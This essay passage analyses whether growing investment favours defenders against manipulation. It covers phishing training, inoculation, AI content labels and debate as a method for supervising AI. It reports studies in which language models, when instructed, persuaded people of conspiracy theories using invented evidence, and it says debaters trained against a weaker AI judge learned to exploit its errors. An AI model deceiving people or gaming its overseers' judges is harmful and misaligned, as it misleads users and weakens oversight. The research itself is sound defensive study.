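Doubts about the concept began in security studies. In 1984 the political scientist Jack Levy concluded that the offense-defense balance was too vague and too broad to be useful in theory. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) describes disagreements that persisted long afterward. Scholars define the balance differently, and they disagree about whether geography and military doctrine count and whether a balance describes a whole period or one conflict.

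Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that claims about the balance in cyberspace as a whole are misguided, because a balance depends on two particular adversaries, their skills and their goals. Slayton also thinks the balance should include the value of success, not just the cost. For example, the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear facilities probably cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions, so defense had the advantage on cost alone. But both sides seem to have valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year, so the cost was unlikely to deter either.

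The balance also depends on the attacker's goal. In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton notes that breaking into a computer can be cheap, while sabotaging machinery through it requires detailed knowledge of the machinery. The difficulty of persuasion varies at least as much, since getting a password from a distracted employee is far easier than changing the employee's religion. The value of the goal matters too, because a fraudster who spends $500 to steal $50,000 profits whether the bank's defenses cost more or less than $500.

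Slayton doubts that anyone can precisely estimate a cyberattack's chance of success. Slayton notes in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* that intruders seldom reveal their failed attempts, and an organizer of a US National Security Agency exercise said that the organizers did not count them either. Manipulation outside the laboratory is hard to measure for the same reason, since fraudsters don't publish their failures. Laboratory researchers can record every attempt at persuasion, which makes persuasion easier to measure than cyberwar in this respect.

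*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that cyber conflict favors offense and nine that it favors defense. Lohn concludes that a single balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable, because people care about several outcomes, which can move in different directions. For example, a small country might gain influence by threatening a larger one's networks even as attacks become rarer. People who have to remember thirty passwords are burdened by the risk of attack even if no one attacks them. Even attackers' costs are hard to establish, and estimates of them differ by a factor of a million.

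A critic of defensive acceleration, Buterin's program for speeding up protective technologies, argued in 2026 that strategy and institutions matter more than technology. Two rivals have two balances, one for each direction of attack. Suppose Red must spend $2 to overcome each $1 of Blue's defense, while Blue must spend only $1 to overcome each $5 of Red's defense. Both sides then get more from attacking than from defending. A dollar Red spends on attack offsets $0.50 of Blue's defense, while a dollar it spends on defense offsets only $0.20 of Blue's attack. For Blue, the figures are $5 and $2. Improving Blue's defense a little would not change either side's incentives.

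A stronger defense can also move the danger elsewhere. If a social network blocks fraudsters, they may start phoning people, and cooperation between police forces might then achieve more than a better filter. But this criticism, like Slayton's and Lohn's, applies mainly to sweeping claims and much less to the specific balances Garfinkel and Dafoe have in mind.

### When a shift toward defense makes things worse

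Even a well-defined balance does not determine how well off people are. Bressler and colleagues model two equally strong states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Each has resources of 1 per period and spends a on arms. In the simplest version, the values of peace and of attacking are

peace = (1 − a + V/2) / (1 − d)

attack = 1 − a + p × [V − c + d(1 + L)] / (1 − d)

V is the value of the issues in dispute, which the states share equally in peace. L is the value of the other state's territory, c is the cost of war, and d is how much the states value the next period compared with this one. The attacker wins with probability p, which rises with offensive advantage. After a war, the winner no longer needs arms, and the loser gets nothing from then on.

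For example, let V be 0.4, L be 0.5, c be 0.2 and d be 0.9. If each state spends 10 percent of its resources on arms, peace is worth 11, and attacking is better than peace only if the chance of winning exceeds about 65 percent. If each has to spend 30 percent, peace is worth only 9 and a 54 percent chance is enough, so war is more tempting when peace requires more spending on arms.

In the fuller versions of the model, welfare falls and then rises as offensive advantage grows. States do best when defense has a large advantage, because they can deter attacks cheaply. As attacking gets easier, they must spend more on deterrence, until peace breaks down. States do worst when neither attackers nor defenders have an advantage, because extra arms then make the most difference, so states arm heavily and fight long wars. With a large offensive advantage, wars are likely but shorter, and conquest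 can end the rivalry. Qin Shi Huang's nine-year conquest of China, for example, ended more than two centuries of warfare between its states.

A shift from strong offense toward an even balance can make states worse off. Bressler and colleagues urge caution about this result, because leaders have often started wars that they expected to win quickly and then fought for years.

Part of this may carry over to persuasion. When rival campaigns are evenly matched, an extra dollar can decide the result, so both may spend heavily and largely cancel each other out. But the benefits of strong offense carry over less well. In the model, conquest helps because the winner can stop arming. The equivalent in persuasion would be one movement winning everyone over, which would also remove the disagreement that helps people notice mistakes. Kokotajlo feared a similar outcome, in which unequal access to persuasion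 tools would leave the world with fewer, more powerful ideologies.

### Telling attack from defense

In a war, the attacker is usually the side whose army crosses the border. Persuasion has no comparable marker, and the same message can inform or manipulate. A doctor who tells patients "This drug can damage the liver" and explains that the risk is one in a million is giving them useful information. A rival manufacturer might use the same true sentence to frighten patients and leave out how small the risk is. A detector given only the sentence cannot distinguish the two uses. Slayton describes a similar problem with breaking into an adversary's computers to gather intelligence, where offense and defense differ in intent rather than technique.

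The tools are just as hard to classify. Kokotajlo pointed out that developers could train a chatbot to convince people that a conspiracy theory is false or that a government is good. He also expected ideological groups to use persuasion tools on their own followers to protect them against rival ideas, which is defense from the group's point of view but can look like indoctrination to outsiders. Mercier mentions that during the Second World War, the German government tried to discredit the BBC when Germans had stopped believing the government's own propaganda. The government could have described this as protecting the public from foreign manipulation.

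The target may also gain from being persuaded. Unlike a country that loses a province, a smoker whom a health campaign persuades to quit is probably better off. If S counted all persuasion, stopping that campaign would be a success for defense. Counting only manipulation removes most of the problem, but a campaign that unfairly frightens smokers by exaggerating the danger might still save lives. The analyst therefore has to decide whether S measures unfair influence or harm.

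Each side may also regard the other as the attacker. Defense One's *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar* (2017) explains that Russia might see American implants in its networks as preparation for an attack and take "defensive" measures that threaten the United States. Persuasion can escalate in the same way. A government that broadcasts into a neighboring country may think it is correcting lies, while the neighbor sees foreign propaganda and broadcasts back. If both double their budgets, each will believe that spending on attack and defense has doubled, but they will disagree about which budget pays for attack and which pays for defense.

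This objection is strong for political and moral disputes but weak for fraud. A fraudster knows the story is false, and the victim, the bank and the police would all call the fraudster the attacker. In politics, an analyst can narrow the disagreement by defining an attack by its means, such as forged evidence or false identities, and not by whom it helps, so that both parties to a dispute can be attackers. Misleading people with selected true facts is much harder to classify, because every argument leaves something out.

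### One tactic, one audience, one measure

These objections still allow for a balance specific to one tactic, one audience and one measure of success. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) studies a case this narrow. The tactic is a conversation in which a language model is told to argue for one side of a political question, the audience is the people in the experiments, and success means moving them toward that side.

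The defense is a short warning that language models can sound persuasive without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can instruct them to manipulate. A more specific version adds that this model has instructions to make the reader agree or disagree with the claim under discussion. The warnings helped protect people, but extending the result to other defenses or audiences would require more evidence. Outside an experiment, for instance, people rarely know what instructions a model has, so the specific warning would rarely be possible.

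Researchers can still ask whether the four conditions for OD-scaling hold for a particular kind of manipulation, and the answer may differ between kinds.

Judging the offense-defense balance for manipulation as a whole requires adding these contests together, and the answer can depend on how one adds them. In the following made-up example, both sides double their investment in two kinds of fraud.

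| Type of fraud | Loss per victim | Victims before | Victims after | Total loss before | Total loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake calls from a bank | $200 | 1,000 | 500 | $0.2 million | $0.1 million |
| Romance scams | $20,000 | 100 | 150 | $2 million | $3 million |
| Both | | 1,100 | 650 | $2.2 million | $3.1 million |

The number of victims falls by 41 percent, while the money lost rises by 41 percent. Growth has helped defenders by the first measure and attackers by the second, and more data about these frauds would not settle which measure matters more.

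The separate balances can also affect one another. If some of the extra romance scams come from criminals who can no longer fake a bank's number, a study of bank calls alone would overstate what the defense achieved. Researchers would have to follow the same audience across several tactics to find out how much manipulation a defense prevents and how much it shifts from one tactic to another.

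## Whether weaknesses in people can be patched

Defensive saturation prevents manipulation only if a tactic stops working once defenders have guarded against it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model this always happens, because a flaw that the defender finds is useless to the attacker. Training and warnings protect people less reliably. Adding imperfect patches to the model shows how reliable training and warnings need to be.

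### Patches that sometimes fail

The following extension is not Garfinkel and Dafoe's own. Suppose there are N manipulation tactics, and the attacker and defender each invest x, which is enough to find x of them. The chance that the defender has found any particular tactic is x/N, and a patch works with probability q. Each of the attacker's x tactics therefore still works with probability 1 − qx/N, and the attacker's expected success is

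E[S] = x(1 − qx/N), for x up to N

The attacker's success peaks at x = N/(2q). If q is more than one half, it peaks before the defender has found every tactic, then falls. If q is one half or less, it keeps rising until every tactic has been found. In both cases it ends at N(1 − q), which is zero only if patches never fail.

The table shows the attacker's expected success when there are ten tactics.

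| Investment by each side | q = 1 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

When q is 0.9, OD-scaling still occurs, but the attacker keeps the equivalent of one working tactic. When q is 0.6, the fall at the end is hardly noticeable, and when q is 0.4, there is no fall.

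New tactics make this worse by raising N. If there are 20 tactics instead of ten and q is 0.9, an investment of ten on each side leaves the attacker with 5.5 working tactics instead of one. Even if the defender eventually finds all 20, two will still work. If the supply of tactics never runs out, as in the power-law model of software flaws, the defender will never find them all.

For people, q is the proportion by which a defense reduces a tactic's success. It depends on whether the defense reaches someone, whether they remember it at the right moment, and whether remembering it is enough. If each of these holds 80 percent of the time, q is only about 0.51.

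### Phishing training at a hospital system

Phishing is a good place to estimate q, because an employer can send its staff fake phishing emails and count how many click. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed eight monthly rounds of such emails at UC San Diego Health, covering 19,789 employees. The hospital system randomly assigned staff to a control group or to one of four kinds of training. Staff in the training groups who clicked a link immediately saw a lesson on spotting phishing, while those in the control group saw an error page.

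Training made little difference. Across ten emails, the average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower among trained staff. After adjusting for the type of email and other factors, Ho and colleagues estimate that training made people 9.5 percent less likely to click, so q was about 0.1. In the model with ten tactics, the attacker would still have nine that work.

One reason is that staff barely looked at the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 percent of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email than those who received one but didn't finish it. This difference may partly reflect the kind of person who finishes a lesson, but even if training caused all of it, q would be only about 0.2.

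The average also hides differences between emails. A fake warning about a login fooled 3.4 percent of the control group and about 1.1 percent of trained staff, which suggests a q of roughly two thirds. A fake change to the vacation policy fooled about 31 percent of both groups, so q was close to zero. An attacker who tried both would soon learn to use the vacation email.

Persistence also helped the attacker. About 10 percent of staff clicked on a fake email in the first month, but by the eighth month 56 percent had clicked on at least one. Hundreds of people avoided seven fake emails and then fell for the eighth.

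Staff also had to take a security course every year, and Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently someone had taken it and how likely they were to click. Either the course did not help or the benefit faded very quickly. In earlier studies they cite, gains in security quiz scores disappeared within one to five months.

They also describe a trial at another organization in which training worked no better than emails that only warned staff of consequences for failing future tests. If that result is right, training may mostly remind people to be careful rather than make them better at recognizing phishing. The hospital trial doesn't show which is true, because it counted clicks on fake emails but not how often staff ignored genuine ones.

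### Better judgment or more suspicion

A defense can reduce belief in false messages by improving discernment, the ability to tell true from false, or by making people more suspicious of all messages, including true ones. Suppose someone believes 80 percent of true headlines and 40 percent of false ones. Training that improves discernment might reduce belief in the false headlines to 20 percent without changing belief in the true ones. Training that only increases suspicion might also reduce belief in the false headlines to 20 percent, but lower belief in the true ones to 60 percent. A study that tested only false headlines would find the same benefit in both cases.

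General suspicion makes people reject many true headlines because, as Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) point out in *Re-examining the bad news game*, most people see much more true news than false news. If the person in the example sees 950 true headlines and 50 false ones, becoming more suspicious stops them from believing ten false headlines but makes them reject another 190 true ones.

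Most people may already be too suspicious. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) combined results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People were good at telling true news from false, but they were better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true. This supports Mercier's view that people are not especially gullible. A defense that makes people more suspicious would also worsen their tendency to doubt true news.

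In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes, Aitken and colleagues tested three common defenses on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong: fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. People held fewer false beliefs afterward but were also more skeptical.

### What inoculation improves

Psychological inoculation means warning people about a manipulation tactic before they encounter it, usually with a weakened example and an explanation of how the tactic works. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies with 85,373 participants, found that inoculation made misleading content seem less credible (d = 0.35) and made people less willing to share it (d = 0.23). The d values are differences between groups in standard deviations, and researchers usually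 call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. These figures cover only misleading content, so they don't show whether people also lost trust in accurate content.

Two other meta-analyses measured discernment separately from suspicion and reached opposite conclusions about inoculation. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that inoculation games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that inoculation and media literacy training only made people more likely to call news false. Paying people for correct answers did improve discernment, which suggests that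 some mistakes come from a lack of effort.

Research on the game Bad News may help explain why the results conflict. Players learn six manipulation tactics by pretending to spread misinformation. In the first evaluation, with more than 14,000 players, suspicion rose more than twice as much as discernment (d = 0.40 against 0.17). Even the gain in discernment is doubtful, because the true headlines were so well known that players had almost no room to improve on them. Most later experiments that Seabrooke and colleagues review found no significant gain in discernment, and most of the gains were small.

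One study in India had found a larger gain (d = 0.45), but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterward, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 150 Indian participants, varied which set came first, and found no significant change in discernment or suspicion.

The disagreement is partly between research groups. Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote the first evaluation of Bad News, also co-wrote the favorable meta-analysis, while two researchers who worked on the Indian replication had earlier published a critical one. Both sides have large datasets, so it would be wrong to dismiss either. But if inoculation greatly improved discernment, the results probably wouldn't depend this much on the choice of studies and methods.

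### From recognizing a tactic to resisting it

Inoculation seems to help people recognize a tactic when they are asked to look for it. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to Instagram users aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom. The campaign targeted 375,597 people. One to ten days later, the researchers polled users, asking them to identify the manipulation in an invented headline. About 60 percent of those who had watched at least half the video answered correctly, compared with 38 percent of a control group. Five months later, the gap was still 22 percentage points.

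The video cost $8.25 per thousand times it appeared, so reaching a whole population would be affordable. If each wrong answer counts as a success for the manipulator, the video reduced such successes by about a third, still short of half. This estimate is probably too high, because only about 1 percent of users answered the poll, and the users who chose to watch the video may have differed from the rest. The poll also had only one headline, which was manipulative, so someone who had become suspicious of every headline would have done as well as someone with better judgment.

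Recognizing manipulation in a poll is also easier than noticing it while scrolling. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated feed and watched a video of about 90 seconds partway through. The video reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts only when the feed contained nothing but artificial posts written to test that tactic, and the effect was small (d = 0.16). It had no clear effect on sharing or liking when the feed contained real posts or a mixture of tactics.

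This is a serious problem for saturation. A software patch works whether or not the user is paying attention, but defenders could teach people every known tactic and still leave them exposed if they don't think to apply the lessons.

### How quickly the protection fades

People also forget what they have learned. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments on this with 11,759 participants. A text that prepared people for a specific false claim about climate science had a large effect at first (d = 0.74), which fell to 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29. Playing Bad News had a similar effect at first (0.78), but it was no longer statistically significant after nine days. A video about emotional manipulation had a smaller initial effect (0.30), but 78 percent of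 it remained after 29 days.

Even the slower rate of forgetting could matter in the model. If a patch starts with a q of 0.6 and loses 22 percent of its effect, q falls to about 0.47, just below the minimum needed for growth to favor the defender.

Reminders help the protection last. People who watched a second video about how to spot the tactic, nine days after the first, showed no loss of protection at 29 days. A second video that only stressed the threat of misinformation helped less. Across the experiments, people who remembered more tended to keep more of their protection.

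This need not take much time. Showing everyone a 90-second video on each of 20 tactics twice a year would take an hour per person. Remembering all 20 may be harder. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that their video's effect lasted because it taught only one tactic, and note that lessons covering several are broader but harder to remember. Defenders may therefore have to choose between covering many tactics weakly and covering a few well.

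### Labels and warnings about AI

Another possible patch is to tell people when AI wrote a message. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes that the European Union's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content. A company that obeys the law can easily label every message, and readers don't have to remember any training.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested whether labeling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive in an experiment on 1,601 Americans (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026). Each participant read a message written by GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, others saw one saying that a human policy expert had, and the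 rest saw no label. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it.

The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by 0.11 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the low end of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the effect. It also didn't change how accurate people thought the messages were.

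However, the researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages, so readers had no particular reason to discount them. A label only identifies who wrote a message, so one that made these messages less persuasive would have weakened fair arguments. The word "expert" may also have reassured people. The experiment is good evidence that labels don't reduce persuasion in general, but it didn't test whether they help against deception.

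Other experiments did use false or misleading content, with results that are not encouraging. The Debrief describes one in which disclosing that AI was involved reduced people's discernment, making correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible.

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) gave people a one-sided AI-written article in favor of trickle-down economics. In two experiments with 1,223 participants, a warning that explained why AI can be biased or wrong reduced trust in AI-generated information generally but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the article afterward did reduce its influence, and combining the correction with the warning eliminated it. But a correction, like any fact-check, deals with only one article and has to reach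 the people who read it.

Short warnings have helped against chatbots instructed to argue for one side of a political question. Those warnings concerned the conversation people were about to have, which may be easier to act on than general advice about AI.

### Patches around the person

Defenders can also change people's environment so that protection depends less on anyone noticing a trick. The hospital trial accidentally tested one such defense, an ordinary email filter. The hospital system had to set its email software to let the fake phishing emails through, but in each of two months the setting was wrong for one part of the control group, and the software quarantined nearly all the fake emails sent to those people. The filter's q for those emails was close to 1, while months of training achieved a q of about 0.1.

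Real attackers are harder to stop because they can rewrite an email until it gets past the filter. The hospital's fake emails came from a commercial training service and were not designed to evade it. Ho and colleagues also cite a 2023 IBM study in which phishing was still the largest single source of successful breaches, after two decades of research on filters. Stricter filters also block more genuine messages, a mistake that suspicious people make too.

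Call-back rules and second approvals work differently, because they protect an action instead of relying on staff to recognize a tactic. Suppose a company forbids staff to change a supplier's bank details until they have called the supplier on a number already on file. The rule applies whether the request came in a clumsy email, in a perfect imitation of the supplier's voice or by a method nobody has invented yet. The company only needs to list the actions that could do serious damage, such as sending money, resetting passwords and granting access. That list is much shorter than a complete list of tactics, and it doesn't grow when new tactics appear.

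These rules can also improve discernment, because they stop fake requests but let genuine ones through after a delay, whereas a suspicious employee might reject both.

A rule works only if people follow it. If staff skip the call 5 percent of the time, q can be no higher than 0.95, and a manipulator will try to make them skip it by claiming the request is urgent. Software can remove that choice by blocking a payment until a second person approves it, and this protection doesn't fade as memories do. But as with other layers of defense, a second approval adds little if the second person trusts the first.

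The case for these rules rests mainly on how they work, since none of the trials above measured how often people follow them or how often attackers get around them. Attackers could also turn to actions the rules don't cover, such as payments too small to need approval. Still, for fraud against organizations, enforced checks on a short list of actions come much closer to full coverage than training does. Banks can offer individuals some of the same protection by delaying unusual transfers.

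Beliefs and votes are much harder to protect this way. People can change their minds about a policy without a second signature, and few would accept a system that required one. Filters and corrections can help, but much of the defense against political persuasion has to come from people's own judgment, where patches have worked least well.

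## Whether truth gives the defender an advantage

People may judge more accurately when someone answers the manipulator. A voter who hears a false claim about a candidate might also hear the candidate's reply, and a second AI could point out a deceptive chatbot's errors during the conversation. If both sides are equally skilled, the defender might win because its claims are true. But a narrow win would fall short of local defense superiority, which requires that the manipulator achieve almost nothing against anyone the defender also reaches.

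### When competition brings out the truth

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, model interested parties who choose what to tell a decision-maker, who can verify what they say. A sophisticated decision-maker may not need competition between the parties to learn the truth. Suppose the seller of a used car can show a genuine inspection report. A buyer who knows this will take a missing report as a sign of a bad car, so sellers of all but the worst cars have a reason to show theirs. A naive buyer won't draw that conclusion, so the seller of a bad car gains by keeping quiet.

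Competition can make up for some of the listener's naivety if the parties' interests are opposed enough, because one side wants to reveal what the other hides. But Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally sufficient when the listener is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

Competition can even reduce what people learn. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example in which two companies each sell a drug that has a 20 percent chance of working well for any given patient. Half of all patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug will probably work well for them. Each company can stay silent or let every patient find out whether its drug will work well for them. The table gives the share of patients who buy from company 1, then from company 2.

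| | Company 2 stays silent | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 stays silent | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

If the two companies cooperated, they would tell patients everything and both would sell more. But each does better by staying silent whatever the other does, because a company that discloses alone drives away the four in five patients its drug won't help. Both therefore stay silent, and patients learn nothing.

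The result reverses if each company can also reveal the facts about its rival's drug. Each then wants to expose the other, and patients learn about both. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition is guaranteed to leave people no less informed than cooperation would, whatever the parties want, only if each party can reveal as much alone as all of them could together. A fact-checker who can investigate a public claim comes close to meeting this condition. A bank that wants to warn a customer about a caller usually doesn't, because only the caller knows who is calling and why.

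These models also rely on assumptions that often fail when people are busy or inattentive:

- Everyone sees all the information. In practice, a fraudster's target may hear only from the fraudster.
- Information is free to produce. Inventing a false claim can take seconds, and refuting it can take hours of research.
- Nobody can lie about the evidence. In Milgrom and Roberts's model the parties' information is verifiable, but manipulators can fabricate documents and voices.
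- Nobody can drown out the other side with useless messages, because the listener can process everything at no cost.

The last assumption affects how the balance scales with investment. If someone reads ten messages out of a thousand, and five of the thousand correct a false rumor, they have about a 5 percent chance of seeing a correction. If both sides produce twice as many messages, the chance is still about 5 percent, because the person still reads only ten.

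### False arguments that nobody can cheaply refute

Even an attentive listener gains little if the defender knows that a claim is false but cannot show why. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in *Debate update* when they tested debate as a way to supervise AI. People argued for right and wrong answers to physics questions in front of human judges, and the dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

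Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is easy to prove composite but extremely hard to factor. A liar argues that it has no prime factors by claiming that it has none below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always identify a false one could factor the number. The honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the liar can say the same about the honest debater's proof.

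Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could explain that their proof is far easier to check. The physics arguments worried them more. A liar picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the liar's answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The liar then supports that claim in the same way, and keeps repeating the process. After enough steps, the argument probably contains several false claims, and neither debater knows which they are. Honest arguments can depend on just as many steps.

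Longer arguments favor a dishonest arguer because their errors are harder to find. If an argument has 200 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 5 percent chance of finding the error. With 400 steps, the chance is 2.5 percent. AI makes long arguments easy to produce, while the number of steps a person is willing to check stays about the same. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check or if it would take many errors to overturn it.

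*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. One AI, the prover, breaks its case into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden its error so well that even it cannot find it, it cannot show that the estimator's doubts are misplaced, so it loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average with about as much computation as the prover uses.

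But some true arguments lose too. The method protects a true argument only if small changes in the probabilities of its steps don't overturn the conclusion. (An early version of the proof defined this condition incorrectly, and the July 2026 version corrects it.) For example, a conclusion that needs 100 independent steps to be true is 90 percent likely if each step is 99.9 percent certain, but only 37 percent likely if each is 99 percent certain. The method guards against false arguments partly by rejecting all arguments this fragile, including correct ones, much as suspicious people doubt true news.

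### Experiments with two AI debaters

In most recent debate experiments, two copies of the same model argue for opposite answers, so the truthful and misleading sides are equally capable. The usual baseline is a single AI adviser that argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked human judges two-option questions about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. The judges answered correctly 60 percent of the time without help, 78 percent with a single adviser and 88 percent with a debate.

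Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were, for example by having a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. As both debaters became more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate, because arguments for the right answer improved more than arguments for the wrong one. When judges heard only one adviser, accuracy fell as the adviser became more persuasive. This is the most direct evidence that making both sides more persuasive can favor the truth, and it suggests that the benefit depends on the listener hearing both sides.

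But the debaters had a tool that marked their quotations from the story as genuine. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it a dishonest debater could invent a different story, which is close to what many real manipulators do. The debaters' training may also have given the honest side an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that, in debates on subjective questions, models argue more convincingly for positions they already hold. A manipulator could train a model to argue just as convincingly for positions it doesn't hold.

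Later experiments used topics on which people already have opinions. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half skeptics, judged claims about the disease. Debates raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with a single adviser. If the opposing arguments had canceled each other out, the debates would have left accuracy unchanged.

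Judges with mainstream views who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one about 60 percent of the time when a single adviser argued for it. They switched about 13 percent of the time in debates, where an honest debater also argued for the right answer. On the measure of patch reliability used earlier for training and warnings, the honest debater had a q of nearly 0.8. That is far better than phishing training achieved, though these judges spent about 11 minutes on each claim. It still falls short of local defense superiority, since about one attempt in eight succeeded.

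Truth also had some advantage without a debate. Among judges who initially disagreed with the single adviser, the adviser persuaded about 75 percent when it was right and 51 percent when it was wrong.

The benefit was less certain in a larger experiment. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and adviser. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among those who talked with a single adviser. The debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so its score would have risen even if the debate had only made people choose at random. With about a hundred people in each condition, 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing.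 The result was stronger when small groups read a debate and then voted, with more weight given to confident members. Their accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussing the debate with others brought no further improvement.

Carro and colleagues also describe earlier failures of debate. Short debates did not help people answer questions about a text when they lacked full access to the information. When the debaters knew nothing the judge didn't, AI judges were not consistently more accurate with a debate than when they answered directly. When researchers trained debaters to persuade a weaker AI judge, the debaters also learned to exploit its mistakes.

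Their own tests with AI judges were mixed too. Debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 percent, which might be due to chance. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, a lone correct judge gave in to the others more often than a lone incorrect judge did (26 versus 18 percent). In panels of different models, lone incorrect judges gave in more often. A company that wanted software to weigh arguments for its users would therefore do better with a variety of models than with many copies of one.

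All of this assumes the defender is as capable as the attacker. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four ways for weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. Debate succeeded most often at a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Talking people into and out of conspiracy theories

Most manipulation happens with no one arguing the other side, so it also matters whether a lie persuades as well as the truth when neither is challenged. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. A fact-check rated 91 percent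 of the theories false.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards. Average belief in a theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was also about equally persuasive in both directions.

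These results weaken the argument that detectors would push persuaders toward techniques that work better for true claims. Presenting a lot of relevant evidence, which sounds like such a technique, worked about as well for false claims as for true ones in these conversations, because the model could make up evidence and people could not check it as they talked.

Truth regained its advantage when Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The model then raised belief in conspiracy theories by just 4.6 points when arguing for them, but still lowered it by 11.0 points when arguing against them. This was partly because it sometimes argued against a theory it was supposed to promote. A manipulator can leave out such an instruction, so the defender would need a fact-checker that works during the conversation. Even that would miss some manipulation. In the first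 experiment, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 points, which suggests that the model could mislead people with selected facts.

In the fourth experiment, the newer models Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 were more persuasive than GPT-4o in both directions. On average, they raised belief by about 20 points when arguing for the theories and lowered it by about 20 when arguing against them. The comparison with GPT-4o is rough because the participants were different, but it gives no sign that better models favor the truth unless their developers make them. GPT-5.2 did favor the truth. When told to promote the theories, it argued against them in most conversations and lowered belief by 14 points.

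The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show, which is that it produced large shifts more often. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for it.

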